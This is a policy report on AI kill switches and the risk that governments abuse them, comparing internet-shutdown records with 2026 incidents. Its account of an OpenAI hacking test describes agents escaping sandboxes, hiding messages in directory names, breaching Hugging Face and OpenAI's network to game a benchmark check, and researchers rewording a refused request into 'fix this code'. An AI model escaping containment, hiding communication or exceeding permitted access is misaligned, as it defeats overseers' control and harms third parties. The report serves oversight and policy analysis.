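# Designing AI Shutdown and Control Mechanisms That Resist Authoritarian Abuse

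## What AI shutdown mechanisms are and how they can be abused

An AI shutdown mechanism, or kill switch, is any technical means of quickly stopping or restricting an AI system. It can be as narrow as blocking one account or as broad as halting a whole data centre. Other industries have long had similar mechanisms. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt the process when they detect hazardous conditions. In 2026, American lawmakers proposed that AI companies build an equivalent, and some of the proposals would let a government official order its use.

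An official who can shut down a dangerous AI system can also shut down a harmless one that has become inconvenient. The official could use this power to cut people off from a tool for finding information, or to ruin a company that has displeased the government. How far designers can allow emergency shutdowns while preventing this abuse depends on technical details as much as legal ones, starting with what can be switched off.

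### The parts of an AI service

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. Running a model, also called inference, means loading the weights onto specialised chips, which then calculate a response to each request. The largest models need many chips working together, so their weights are usually stored in data centres that the developer owns or rents. Customers use these models over the internet through an account, either on a website or through a programming interface that connects other software to the model. Models increasingly run as agents, which means a surrounding program lets them execute code, open files and send requests in sequence without a person approving each step.

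Several parties can cut off all or part of an AI service. The developer can suspend an account or stop inference for everybody. A network operator can block the traffic, and a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Whoever keeps the weights can encrypt them so that nobody can load them. The party with technical control need not be the model's developer, as Feldgoise and colleagues note, so a shutdown may require several companies to act together. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful systems have no single off switch because they run across many computers. Companies are instead experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their computing resources.

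Suspending accounts works only while the developer controls every copy of the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot switch off the copies. This is one reason for the interest in compute controls, which are rules or technical limits on who may have or use the chips that train and run AI. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast argued that knowledge of algorithms spreads easily, while a handful of countries in East Asia, Europe and North America hold the supply chain for advanced chips. Some researchers would go further and build chips that a distant party could disable by command or by refusing to renew their permission to run. Under one proposal, which Slashdot reported in 2024, a regulator would periodically renew a licence stored on the chip, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence expired. The proposal warned that criminals might attack such a mechanism.

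Most proposals cover only frontier models, the most capable of their time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use stand-ins such as cost and revenue. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, measured at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to remain able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down altogether.

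### The July 2026 incident

Much of the current demand for a shutdown switch stems from an accident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026, its staff were testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had omitted many of the safeguards used in its public products.

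The sandboxes had one opening, a server called Artifactory from which agents could fetch software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Within two weeks, an agent had made the server pass requests to the open internet. By 4 July, the agents' traffic had taken the server down. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and the hacking tests resumed. On 8 July, the agents regained internet access and set up a new message board by encoding text in directory names.

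The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them began looking for answers on other companies' systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the web. The next day agents used flaws that Hugging Face did not know about to run commands on its servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They took some private data. None of this raised their scores. Many already had the right string and were trying to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

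Hugging Face ended the intrusion in its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how automated monitoring flagged the compromise, after which staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. When the company published this on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it, and the agents were still running. From 13 to 19 July they moved through OpenAI's own research network, and they had gained full control of a cluster there by the time an alert led staff to start stopping the test runs. On 20 July OpenAI called Hugging Face to ask for help revoking some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. According to the programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only then that the two were the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21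 July, and later reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed it to researchers.

No government order was involved, and OpenAI could have stopped its own models throughout, but it did not know they needed stopping. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand what it meant. Software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct was not running on these tests. OpenAI found that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The incident is therefore better evidence for monitoring and mandatory reporting than for a government switch, though it offers some support for a switch too. These models ran on machines that their developer controlled, and the developer wanted them stopped. Stopping a model would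 be harder if its developer refused or could not reach the machines it ran on, and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They argued that no law required developers to keep a working ability to intervene, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and in June the Commerce Department had needed to stretch an export law to shut off two models made by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had likewise complained a month earlier that the industry had a "gas pedal" and no "brake pedal", as quoted in the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic,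 Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

Calls for a kill switch predate the July breach, though. President Trump said in April that "there should be" one, according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), and the House bill carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI came forward. This may explain why the bill fits the breach poorly. It covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only companies that offer the system to others, whereas the breach began inside a test and centred on an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the session.

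### The same switch against a lawful user

A shutdown mechanism that works against an AI agent evading its operators, or a company that refuses to comply, must act fast, without the target's consent, and in a way the target cannot undo. These properties make it just as useful against a newspaper, an opposition party or a company whose chatbot has embarrassed a minister. Nothing in the mechanism's design limits it to legitimate targets, so the person who gives the order decides whom it is used against.

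The House bill shows how easily the two can be blurred. It would require companies, among other things, to be able to suspend any account or user that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, or merely of "a violation of law". A separate clause lets the Secretary issue emergency orders only after finding that a serious incident has occurred. But the required ability is broader than the emergency power, and once companies have built it, a later official would need only a new legal basis or a compliant company to use it against one named person, even if the bill's sponsors never intended that.

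In this report, authoritarian abuse means the use of a control power by any government, elected or not, to suppress speech, punish critics or entrench its rule. A definition limited to dictatorships would miss cases that have already arisen. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law that officials had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Any definition based on purpose is hard to apply because officials seldom admit to a bad purpose. They will almost always give a safety reason for an abusive order, and sometimes that reason will be partly true.

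Abuse can take four forms, which call for different defences.

- Total cut-off: a government blocks every AI service in the country during the week of a disputed election.
- Selective denial: a ministry has providers close the accounts of one ethnic group, or of everyone in a rebellious province.
- Punishment of a developer: officials halt a company's models, or bar it from contracts, because its executives criticised them. The judge's finding in the Pentagon case describes conduct of this kind.
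- Threats: an official lets a developer know that its next model will have trouble with the regulator unless the current one speaks more kindly of the president.

Threatening to use a shutdown switch leaves less evidence than other ways of abusing it. A court has no order to review, and users see only that the model's answers have changed. Because no one uses the switch, safeguards that take effect only when it is used do little against threats.

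Selective denial can unintentionally become a total cut-off. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the June order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but the company could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the result was in effect a global shutdown. Foreign governments reconsidered their dependence on American models. By late July the Secretary of State had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch", according to a Reuters report cited in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

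### Two kinds of error

Even an honest official with a shutdown switch will make two kinds of mistakes. A missed stop leaves a real danger running, while a wrongful stop halts something that should have run, or halts far more than the danger required. OpenAI's failure to act on what one of its teams saw in May was a missed stop that lasted nearly eight weeks. The same incident also produced a small wrongful stop. When Hugging Face's staff gave commercial AI models records of the attack to analyze, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which no provider could block.

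With the evidence held fixed, fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other. Suppose a system is dangerous with probability *p*, a missed stop would do harm *M*, and a wrongful stop would do harm *W*. Stopping does less expected harm than waiting when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which is to say when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a wrongful one, a one per cent chance of danger is enough to justify stopping. Narrow measures lower *W*, so they need less evidence. After July, OpenAI adopted a rule that fits this pattern. On the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible when a pause delays a company's own research by some hours, but it would be much harder to defend for a service that millions of people rely on. The formula also assumes that both harms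 can be measured on one scale, and it is not obvious how to measure the harm of a week in which a country's citizens cannot look things up.

Better detection can reduce both errors at once, but even low error rates may produce many wrongful stops. In a model clause written for a different purpose, deciding when a rule on exporting risky AI models should take effect, LawAI suggests that an automated classifier should wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless cases and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. If a detector with 1% error rates screened a million accounts, 100 of them dangerous, it would catch 99 of the dangerous accounts but also flag 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the flagged accounts would be harmless.

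An honest official would use that list to decide where to start looking, but a dishonest one could use any of its nearly ten thousand entries as a pretext, with a technical finding to support it. The formula can be misused in the same way, because an official who may set *M* alone can always describe a catastrophe large enough to make even the smallest probability sufficient.

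## What the record of internet shutdowns shows

Many governments can already shut down the internet in their own countries, and they have done so often enough to leave a record. An internet shutdown is a government-ordered disruption of internet or phone service, across a whole country or only in chosen places or on chosen platforms. Orders against AI systems are still few and recent, so internet shutdowns are the best evidence of how officials use the power to cut off communications.

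### How often governments use it

The most widely quoted count comes from Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and #KeepItOn, the coalition of campaign groups it works with. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2016, according to The Wire, only 28 countries had a shutdown. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India had 65, together just over half the total. Pakistan came next with 20, then Russia with 19 and Iran with 11. Seven countries were new to the count, including the United States, where TikTok went offline for 14 hours in January under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds.

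These shutdowns included 125 during armed conflict, 64 during protests or political instability, 12 around elections and 11 during school exams, with some counted in two categories. Seventy coincided with murder, torture or other grave abuses. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, governments publicly acknowledged only 33% of the shutdowns during protests. When they did, they usually cited national security or public safety, although most of the protests were against the government or led by opposition parties.

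An official reason can be hard to disprove even when the timing looks bad. In March 2025, Papua New Guinea's police minister blocked Facebook for two days under a national security law passed the year before, citing misinformation and pornography. The prime minister was due in court in a corruption case at the time. Facebook does carry misinformation, and nobody outside the government can show whether the minister acted because of the content or the court case.

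All these totals depend on what counts as one shutdown. Access Now counts any disruption of more than an hour, but it treats a series that follows from one decision as a single shutdown, so Iraq's 52 separate cuts during the 2025 exam season count as six. A platform block that lasts for years counts once in each year. The totals also include air strikes on power stations and hackers' attacks on network operators, although neither closely resembles someone switching off a network.

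The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open internet access, runs a second tracker called Pulse. Pulse recorded 133 shutdowns in 2024, fewer than half of Access Now's total. But for 2025, the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists 59 exam-related shutdowns, compared with Access Now's 11, probably because Pulse counts more of the individual cuts.

The rise since 2023 is small and may not reflect more blackouts. Blocks on messaging and social media platforms rose from 58 to 94 in two years, a bigger increase than in the total. Access Now has also been filling gaps in its data on such blocks, but believes it still misses many local shutdowns in Myanmar. The spread to new countries is harder to dismiss. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* summarises an analysis in which a country with no earlier shutdown had a 9.5% chance of starting one if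 a neighbour had one in force the previous year, and about a 1.0% chance otherwise. Neighbours often share wars and political crises, so this does not prove imitation.

Broader shutdowns tend to be shorter. Of the national shutdowns in the Pulse data, 83.1% lasted a day or less, and the longest lasted 102 days. Blocks on particular services can last for years, and those still in force have a median duration of more than 900 days. The Internet Society notes that regional shutdowns outlast national ones because they cost a government less money and do less damage to its reputation, and the same reasoning fits service blocks. A mistaken narrow block does less harm per day than a mistaken blackout, but if nobody in power has a reason to lift it, it may do more harm in the end than a blackout that is too damaging to the government to sustain. Seventy-five shutdowns carried over from 2025 into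 2026, and *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year.

### From an order to a dead connection

A ministry, regulator or security council usually starts a shutdown by instructing the companies that run the networks. The bluntest way to carry it out is to withdraw routes. Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and if a country's operators stop announcing theirs, the rest of the internet has no path to them. Iran relied mainly on this method in November 2019. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from the outage-monitoring project IODA, describes large differences in when and how providers went offline.

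Operators can instead leave the routes in place and have their routers silently discard the traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that between 80% and 88% of Iran's address blocks remained announced during its shutdowns in 2022 and 2026. Anyone who watched only the announcements would have missed both the blackout and its end. Counting the machines that respond to a scan can also mislead. After each restoration in 2026, the count rose to about 3.6 times its normal level, mostly because a device at Iran's international gateway was sending fake replies.

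Methods milder than a full blackout spare part of the economy. Cutting only mobile data leaves offices and homes with fixed lines online. Iran did this at night for about two weeks in 2022. Throttling slows connections until pages no longer load, as Togo did from 9 a.m. to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025. To block a single platform, an operator drops traffic to the platform's addresses or gives a false answer when a phone looks up its name. All three methods are easier to deny than a blackout, because a user whose app will not load cannot tell whether the government or the phone company is responsible.

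### Why operators comply quickly

Operators "nearly always comply" with shutdown orders, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Digital Pamphlet* (2018). They have little choice, because a mobile operator needs a licence and radio spectrum from the government, and its masts and staff are within reach of the police. Licences commonly oblige the holder to follow security instructions, so refusing one order can put the whole business at risk. When Egypt ordered its networks off in January 2011, Vodafone said that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue the order and that it had to obey. Service stayed off for nearly a week.

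Executives can also lose their jobs. During the January 2026 blackout in Iran, the authorities forced out Alireza Rafiei, the head of the mobile operator Irancell. Public reports suggested that he had resisted the shutdown, while industry insiders attributed his removal to a disagreement about technical methods, according to Filter.Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). His replacement had close ties to the Defence Ministry.

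The speed of a shutdown also depends on how many companies must act. One state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, operates the gateway that carries most of Iran's international traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared the state telecom company, commercial providers and mobile networks in January 2026, and found that each had lost between 94.4% and 98.7% of its visible machines. They take the near-simultaneous collapse of these separately run networks as a sign that the shutdown was imposed at the gateway. The 2019 shutdown, in which providers disconnected by different means, was uneven. Each operator that must act separately adds some delay, and its managers may ask for a written order.

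### India: many orders under published rules

India has the most detailed written procedure of any country that often shuts down the internet. Under its Telecommunications Act of 2023 and rules issued in November 2024, the home secretary of the central government or of a state may suspend service for reasons such as public emergency or public safety. The order must give reasons and name the area, and it may last no more than 15 days. The government must publish the order, a requirement that follows a 2020 Supreme Court ruling. A review committee must examine each order within five days, but its members are senior government officials.

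The longest Indian case began under an earlier version of these rules. In August 2019 the central government revoked the autonomous status of Jammu and Kashmir, detained many of the region's politicians and cut its communications. Officials said they were preventing violence and stopping militants from misusing the network. They restored slow mobile data in January 2020, at first only for approved websites, and fast mobile data in February 2021. The Internet Society says the shutdown lasted more than 550 days, the longest it has recorded in a democracy.

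A limit of 15 days per order did not prevent long shutdowns elsewhere. After ethnic violence broke out in the state of Manipur in May 2023, the state government kept mobile data off for most of seven months by issuing one short order after another. Each order was within the limit, which did not cap the total length of a shutdown.

India had 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, across 12 states and territories, its fewest since 2017. Published rules may have contributed to the fall, though it came years after they were introduced. The rules have also made India's shutdowns easier to count, which is one reason the country led the world rankings for so long. Meanwhile, officials have begun to restrict tools for getting around blocks. In December 2025, authorities in part of Jammu and Kashmir imposed a two-month ban on the unauthorised use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a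 user's traffic is going. Police reportedly searched phones for the banned apps and penalised about 800 people.

### Iran: blackout, then access by permission

Protests over the cost of living began in Iran on 28 December 2025. For the first eleven days, the authorities slowed or cut internet service in particular districts. On 8 January, as the protests grew, the Supreme National Security Council ordered the gateway company to shut down the internet nationwide. Filter.Watch, which monitors Iranian censorship, reports that operators withdrew 98.5% of the addresses under IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems, that afternoon. At 10:15 p.m. the authorities cut the older system, and connectivity fell below 1% of its normal level. Text messages, many landlines and Iran's domestic network of approved websites also went down.

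The Security Council held the legal power, and the communications ministry did little more than the technical work. In early February a deputy minister wrote that the continuing disruption came from "restrictions beyond the control of the Ministry of Communications". The National (2026) reported that he did not explain the cause. Iran had cited national security for an earlier cut, during its war with Israel in June 2025. The January blackout coincided with mass killing. Officials later said that more than 3,000 people had died in the protests. By 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings and was investigating more than 11,730 further cases.

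Iran restored internet access in stages. Text messages returned around 15 January and domestic services two days later. Google Search came back on 18 January while most of the global internet stayed dark, because the authorities were now approving individual services instead of blocking them. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the end of the shutdown to 25 January, but on 12 February traffic was still at 58.9% of its earlier level. A second national blackout, the longest in Iran's history, began on 1 March, the day after war broke out with the United States and Israel, and lasted until 26 May.

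Some people kept their access. State-aligned news agencies continued posting to Telegram and X in January, and selected officials and loyalists had "white SIM cards" that bypassed the filters, though some of these also seem to have stopped working in the first hours of the blackout. A channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, came back on the day he publicly condemned the protests. Merchants who wanted a connection had to register in person and sign a pledge about their conduct. The timing of one channel's return is weak evidence that access was a reward, but a government that grants access person by person can reward people for what they say.

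### Tanzania: an election without the internet

Tanzania voted on 29 October 2025, and the authorities cut off the internet nationwide for five days. The shutdown coincided with a power cut, a curfew and a crackdown in which, according to Amnesty International, security forces used unlawful lethal force against protesters. The authorities reportedly extended the shutdown order to satellite internet, but Rosson and Anthonio cite neither a statute nor an official reason for it, whereas an Indian citizen could look up a statute or reason for a shutdown.

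Tanzania had prepared for the blackout for years. In 2020 it adopted legislation against VPNs and partly restricted the internet around that year's election. It carried out one shutdown that year and eight in 2025. The blackout still did not suppress the evidence of violence. Maria Surungi, a Tanzanian activist, describes how people filmed the violence and got the material online in small batches, although the blackout prevented them from sharing it widely at once. After the blackout, this evidence became central to documenting the crackdown. But a delay can still help a government get through the week in which an election result is announced and disputed.

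### Whether shutdowns achieve their aim

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Jan Rydzak, 2019) compared the timing of Indian shutdowns in 2016 with daily records of protest. Violent protest increased during blackouts, contrary to the usual official claim that shutdowns calm unrest. The effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot, so cutting communications makes violence easier than peaceful protest.

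Rydzak's evidence is weaker because officials cut the network where they already expect trouble, so some of the extra violence might have happened anyway. Records of protest also rely heavily on news reports, and reporters in a blackout may miss incidents, which would tend to make the effect look smaller than it is. In a later study of African countries, Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo found that protest generally continued through shutdowns. Neither study can rule out that a particular shutdown prevented a riot, but they give little support to the claim that shutdowns generally work.

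In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), Anita Gohdes compared national network outages during Syria's civil war with daily lists of killings by government forces and found significantly more killings during the outages. This is consistent with the government cutting communications as part of military offensives. In *Repression Technology* (2020), she used software to classify more than 60,000 records of killings as targeted or indiscriminate. The regime's violence was more indiscriminate where internet access was poor and more often targeted where access was better, apparently because surveillance of people's traffic helped the regime find individuals.

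Some of the pattern Gohdes found may reflect damage from the fighting, since shelling can destroy a telephone exchange as well as kill people at random. Her findings also come from a single war. Still, they suggest that shutdowns may achieve something other than their stated purpose of keeping order. That could help explain why governments have not given them up despite evidence that they fail at that purpose.

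Recent cases are consistent with Rydzak's studies. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms that had not complied with new registration rules. Mass protests followed, the government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. Thailand twice cut internet, phone and electricity supplies to areas across its border with Myanmar to try to stop scam centres. The centres switched to satellite internet and their own generators, and sold power to local residents at a markup. When governments shut down the internet to prevent cheating in exams, students can still cheat by phone call or Bluetooth. Vodafone, which loses business when a government cuts off its customers, concluded in September 2026 that shutdowns often fail to achieve their policy objectives.

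### The American protocol for cutting mobile service

The United States has its own procedure for shutting down mobile service. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels for fear that someone would detonate a bomb by phone. They had no common procedure for dealing with the carriers, and in 2006 a federal communications body adopted one, Standing Operating Procedure 303. It lets senior state homeland security officials or the Department of Homeland Security request a shutdown, which can cover a single tunnel or an entire metropolitan area. The request goes to a national coordinating centre, where staff ask the caller a fixed series of questions to check that the request is genuine and the shutdown necessary, and then notify the carriers. The same centre handles the restoration of service.

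Most of the text is secret. In August 2011 San Francisco's transit agency, BART, turned off mobile service in its own stations to disrupt a protest against a killing by its police. BART used its own equipment and did not invoke the federal procedure, but the shutdown drew attention to the wider power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, requested the document in 2012 and sued the following year. A district judge ordered its release in 2013, but the appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in 2015. The appeals court accepted that disclosure could endanger lives, because someone might use the questions to impersonate an official or to prevent a shutdown during a bomb threat. It sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the department could release parts of the text. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in 2016.

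The government had a fair reason to keep the questions secret, because they work somewhat like a password. That is a much weaker reason to hide the grounds on which an official may order a shutdown, or how long it may last. The designer of an AI switch could put the authentication details in a secret annex and everything else in a public rule, so that a court ruling on one would not settle the other.

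### What carries over to AI

Iran's gateway is the clearest warning, because one instruction to one company was enough to close it. Iran's exemptions also matter, because officials who keep their own access have less reason to restore everybody else's. If a government declares a model too dangerous to run, the order should therefore stop the government's own copies too, perhaps with an exception for people dealing with the emergency. India's experience suggests that a time limit should apply to the total length of a shutdown as well as to each order. Secret orders to AI companies would be harder to detect than network shutdowns. Outside researchers can probe a country's connections, but a user who gets a worse answer from a chatbot cannot tell whether a secret order or a change in company policy is the cause.

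Shutting down AI differs from shutting down the internet in other respects. India has hundreds of internet providers, while only a handful of companies worldwide offer frontier models. A government with jurisdiction over those companies needs to send very few orders, and the orders can affect users in every country. A government without jurisdiction has to block the service at its own border instead, as several have done with chatbots.

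Users can also replace an AI model more easily than an internet connection. Someone whose only mobile network is shut down may have no other way to get online, but someone who loses one AI model can often open another or run an open-weight one. This reduces the harm of a wrongful order against a single provider, and also the benefit of a justified one if the dangerous user can switch too.

The largest difference is that an AI model can itself be the hazard, whereas a network only carries messages between people, and cutting it does not remove the rioter or the scammer. If OpenAI had stopped its agents in early July, the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened. Rydzak's and Gohdes's findings are therefore weak evidence about whether stopping a model would work. The evidence about why governments order shutdowns applies better to AI, because many of the same ministries and security councils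 would give the orders.

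## How governments have already cut off or punished AI providers

In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone worldwide. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over an attempt to blacklist it, and that dispute affects every account of the June order.

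### The June order

Both models were good at finding flaws in software. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with stronger safeguards against misuse than Mythos 5. On 2 June the White House had issued an executive order inviting developers to submit new models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing regime. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

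*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive restricted access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Within hours, Anthropic shut off both affected models and left its others running.

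The Commerce Department lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick sent a second letter removing the controls on both models. The shutdown ended because the official who had started it changed his mind; no court had ruled and no deadline had passed.

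### Two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" showed officials a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

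The government had a stronger case than the one Sacks made. Offering the public a model with this much hacking ability was reasonable only because of its safeguards, so a hole in them weakened the case for the release. Officials who learn of such a hole cannot know how many attackers have already found it, and publishing the evidence would help others find it. Amazon partly owned Anthropic and stood to lose money by raising a false alarm about it. Anthropic had also conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

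Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. According to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, the company says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never genuinely sought its cooperation. It says the only jailbreak it had heard about consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that if a finding like that justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

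Anthropic also showed the research paper behind the dispute to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert. The researchers had taken open-source code with known flaws, planted more, and asked several models to review it for security problems. When Fable 5 refused, they reworded the request as "fix this code". Moussouris concluded that the export controls "harm US cybersecurity", because defenders need a model to find, explain and repair flaws every day.

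Anthropic chose this reviewer, and officials may have had evidence that was not in the paper. Her account also gives the government's case some support, because a safeguard that blocks requests to list flaws but allows requests to repair them can give an attacker much the same information. Still, the public evidence favours Anthropic, mainly because models that Commerce did not act against could do the same work. An independent tester with access to both sides' material might have settled the technical question within days, but the government had no procedure for bringing one in.

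Even if the government's account was accurate, the order did not fit the danger, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left the American criminal with access and locked out a British hospital's security team. It also barred some of the engineers who might have repaired the safeguards. Setting a deadline for a patch would have done far less harm if the government turned out to be wrong about the danger.

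Many observers suspected that the order was revenge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Later in June, however, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. This is some evidence that officials were not targeting only Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order. Rasser argues that the motive need not be settled, because even a sound technical case should have gone through a structured process. He is right about the need for that process, but without written reasons, even an honest official cannot refute the suspicion of revenge.

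### Whether using a model is an export

Export control laws require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to foreign places or persons. The Commerce Department usually changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can also write privately to one company to say that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. This is called an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once, with no public comment. Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world was new.

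Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use it meant, or why a rule about those countries should apply to Canadians. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This provision fits a frontier model better, but it applies only if something is being exported.

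Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If a company in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer there, that counts as an export to Canada. The legal dispute is about whether Anthropic releases any technology when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer. The government might mean any of three things by "technology".

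- **The weights.** These are the technology itself and so the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly any customers.
- **The answers.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool could qualify, as Rozenshtein points out. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models and did not mention any category of answer.
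- **Access itself.** This is what the order restricted, and it is where the government's position is weakest. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology does not release it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

The government's best reply on access concerns distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, giving someone access starts to look like slowly transferring the technology. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also, with much effort, work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs.

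Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls the order's backing "novel and uncertain". Their views are closer than these descriptions suggest, because Rozenshtein's argument is strongest for weights and dangerous answers, and he too doubts that remote use is an export.

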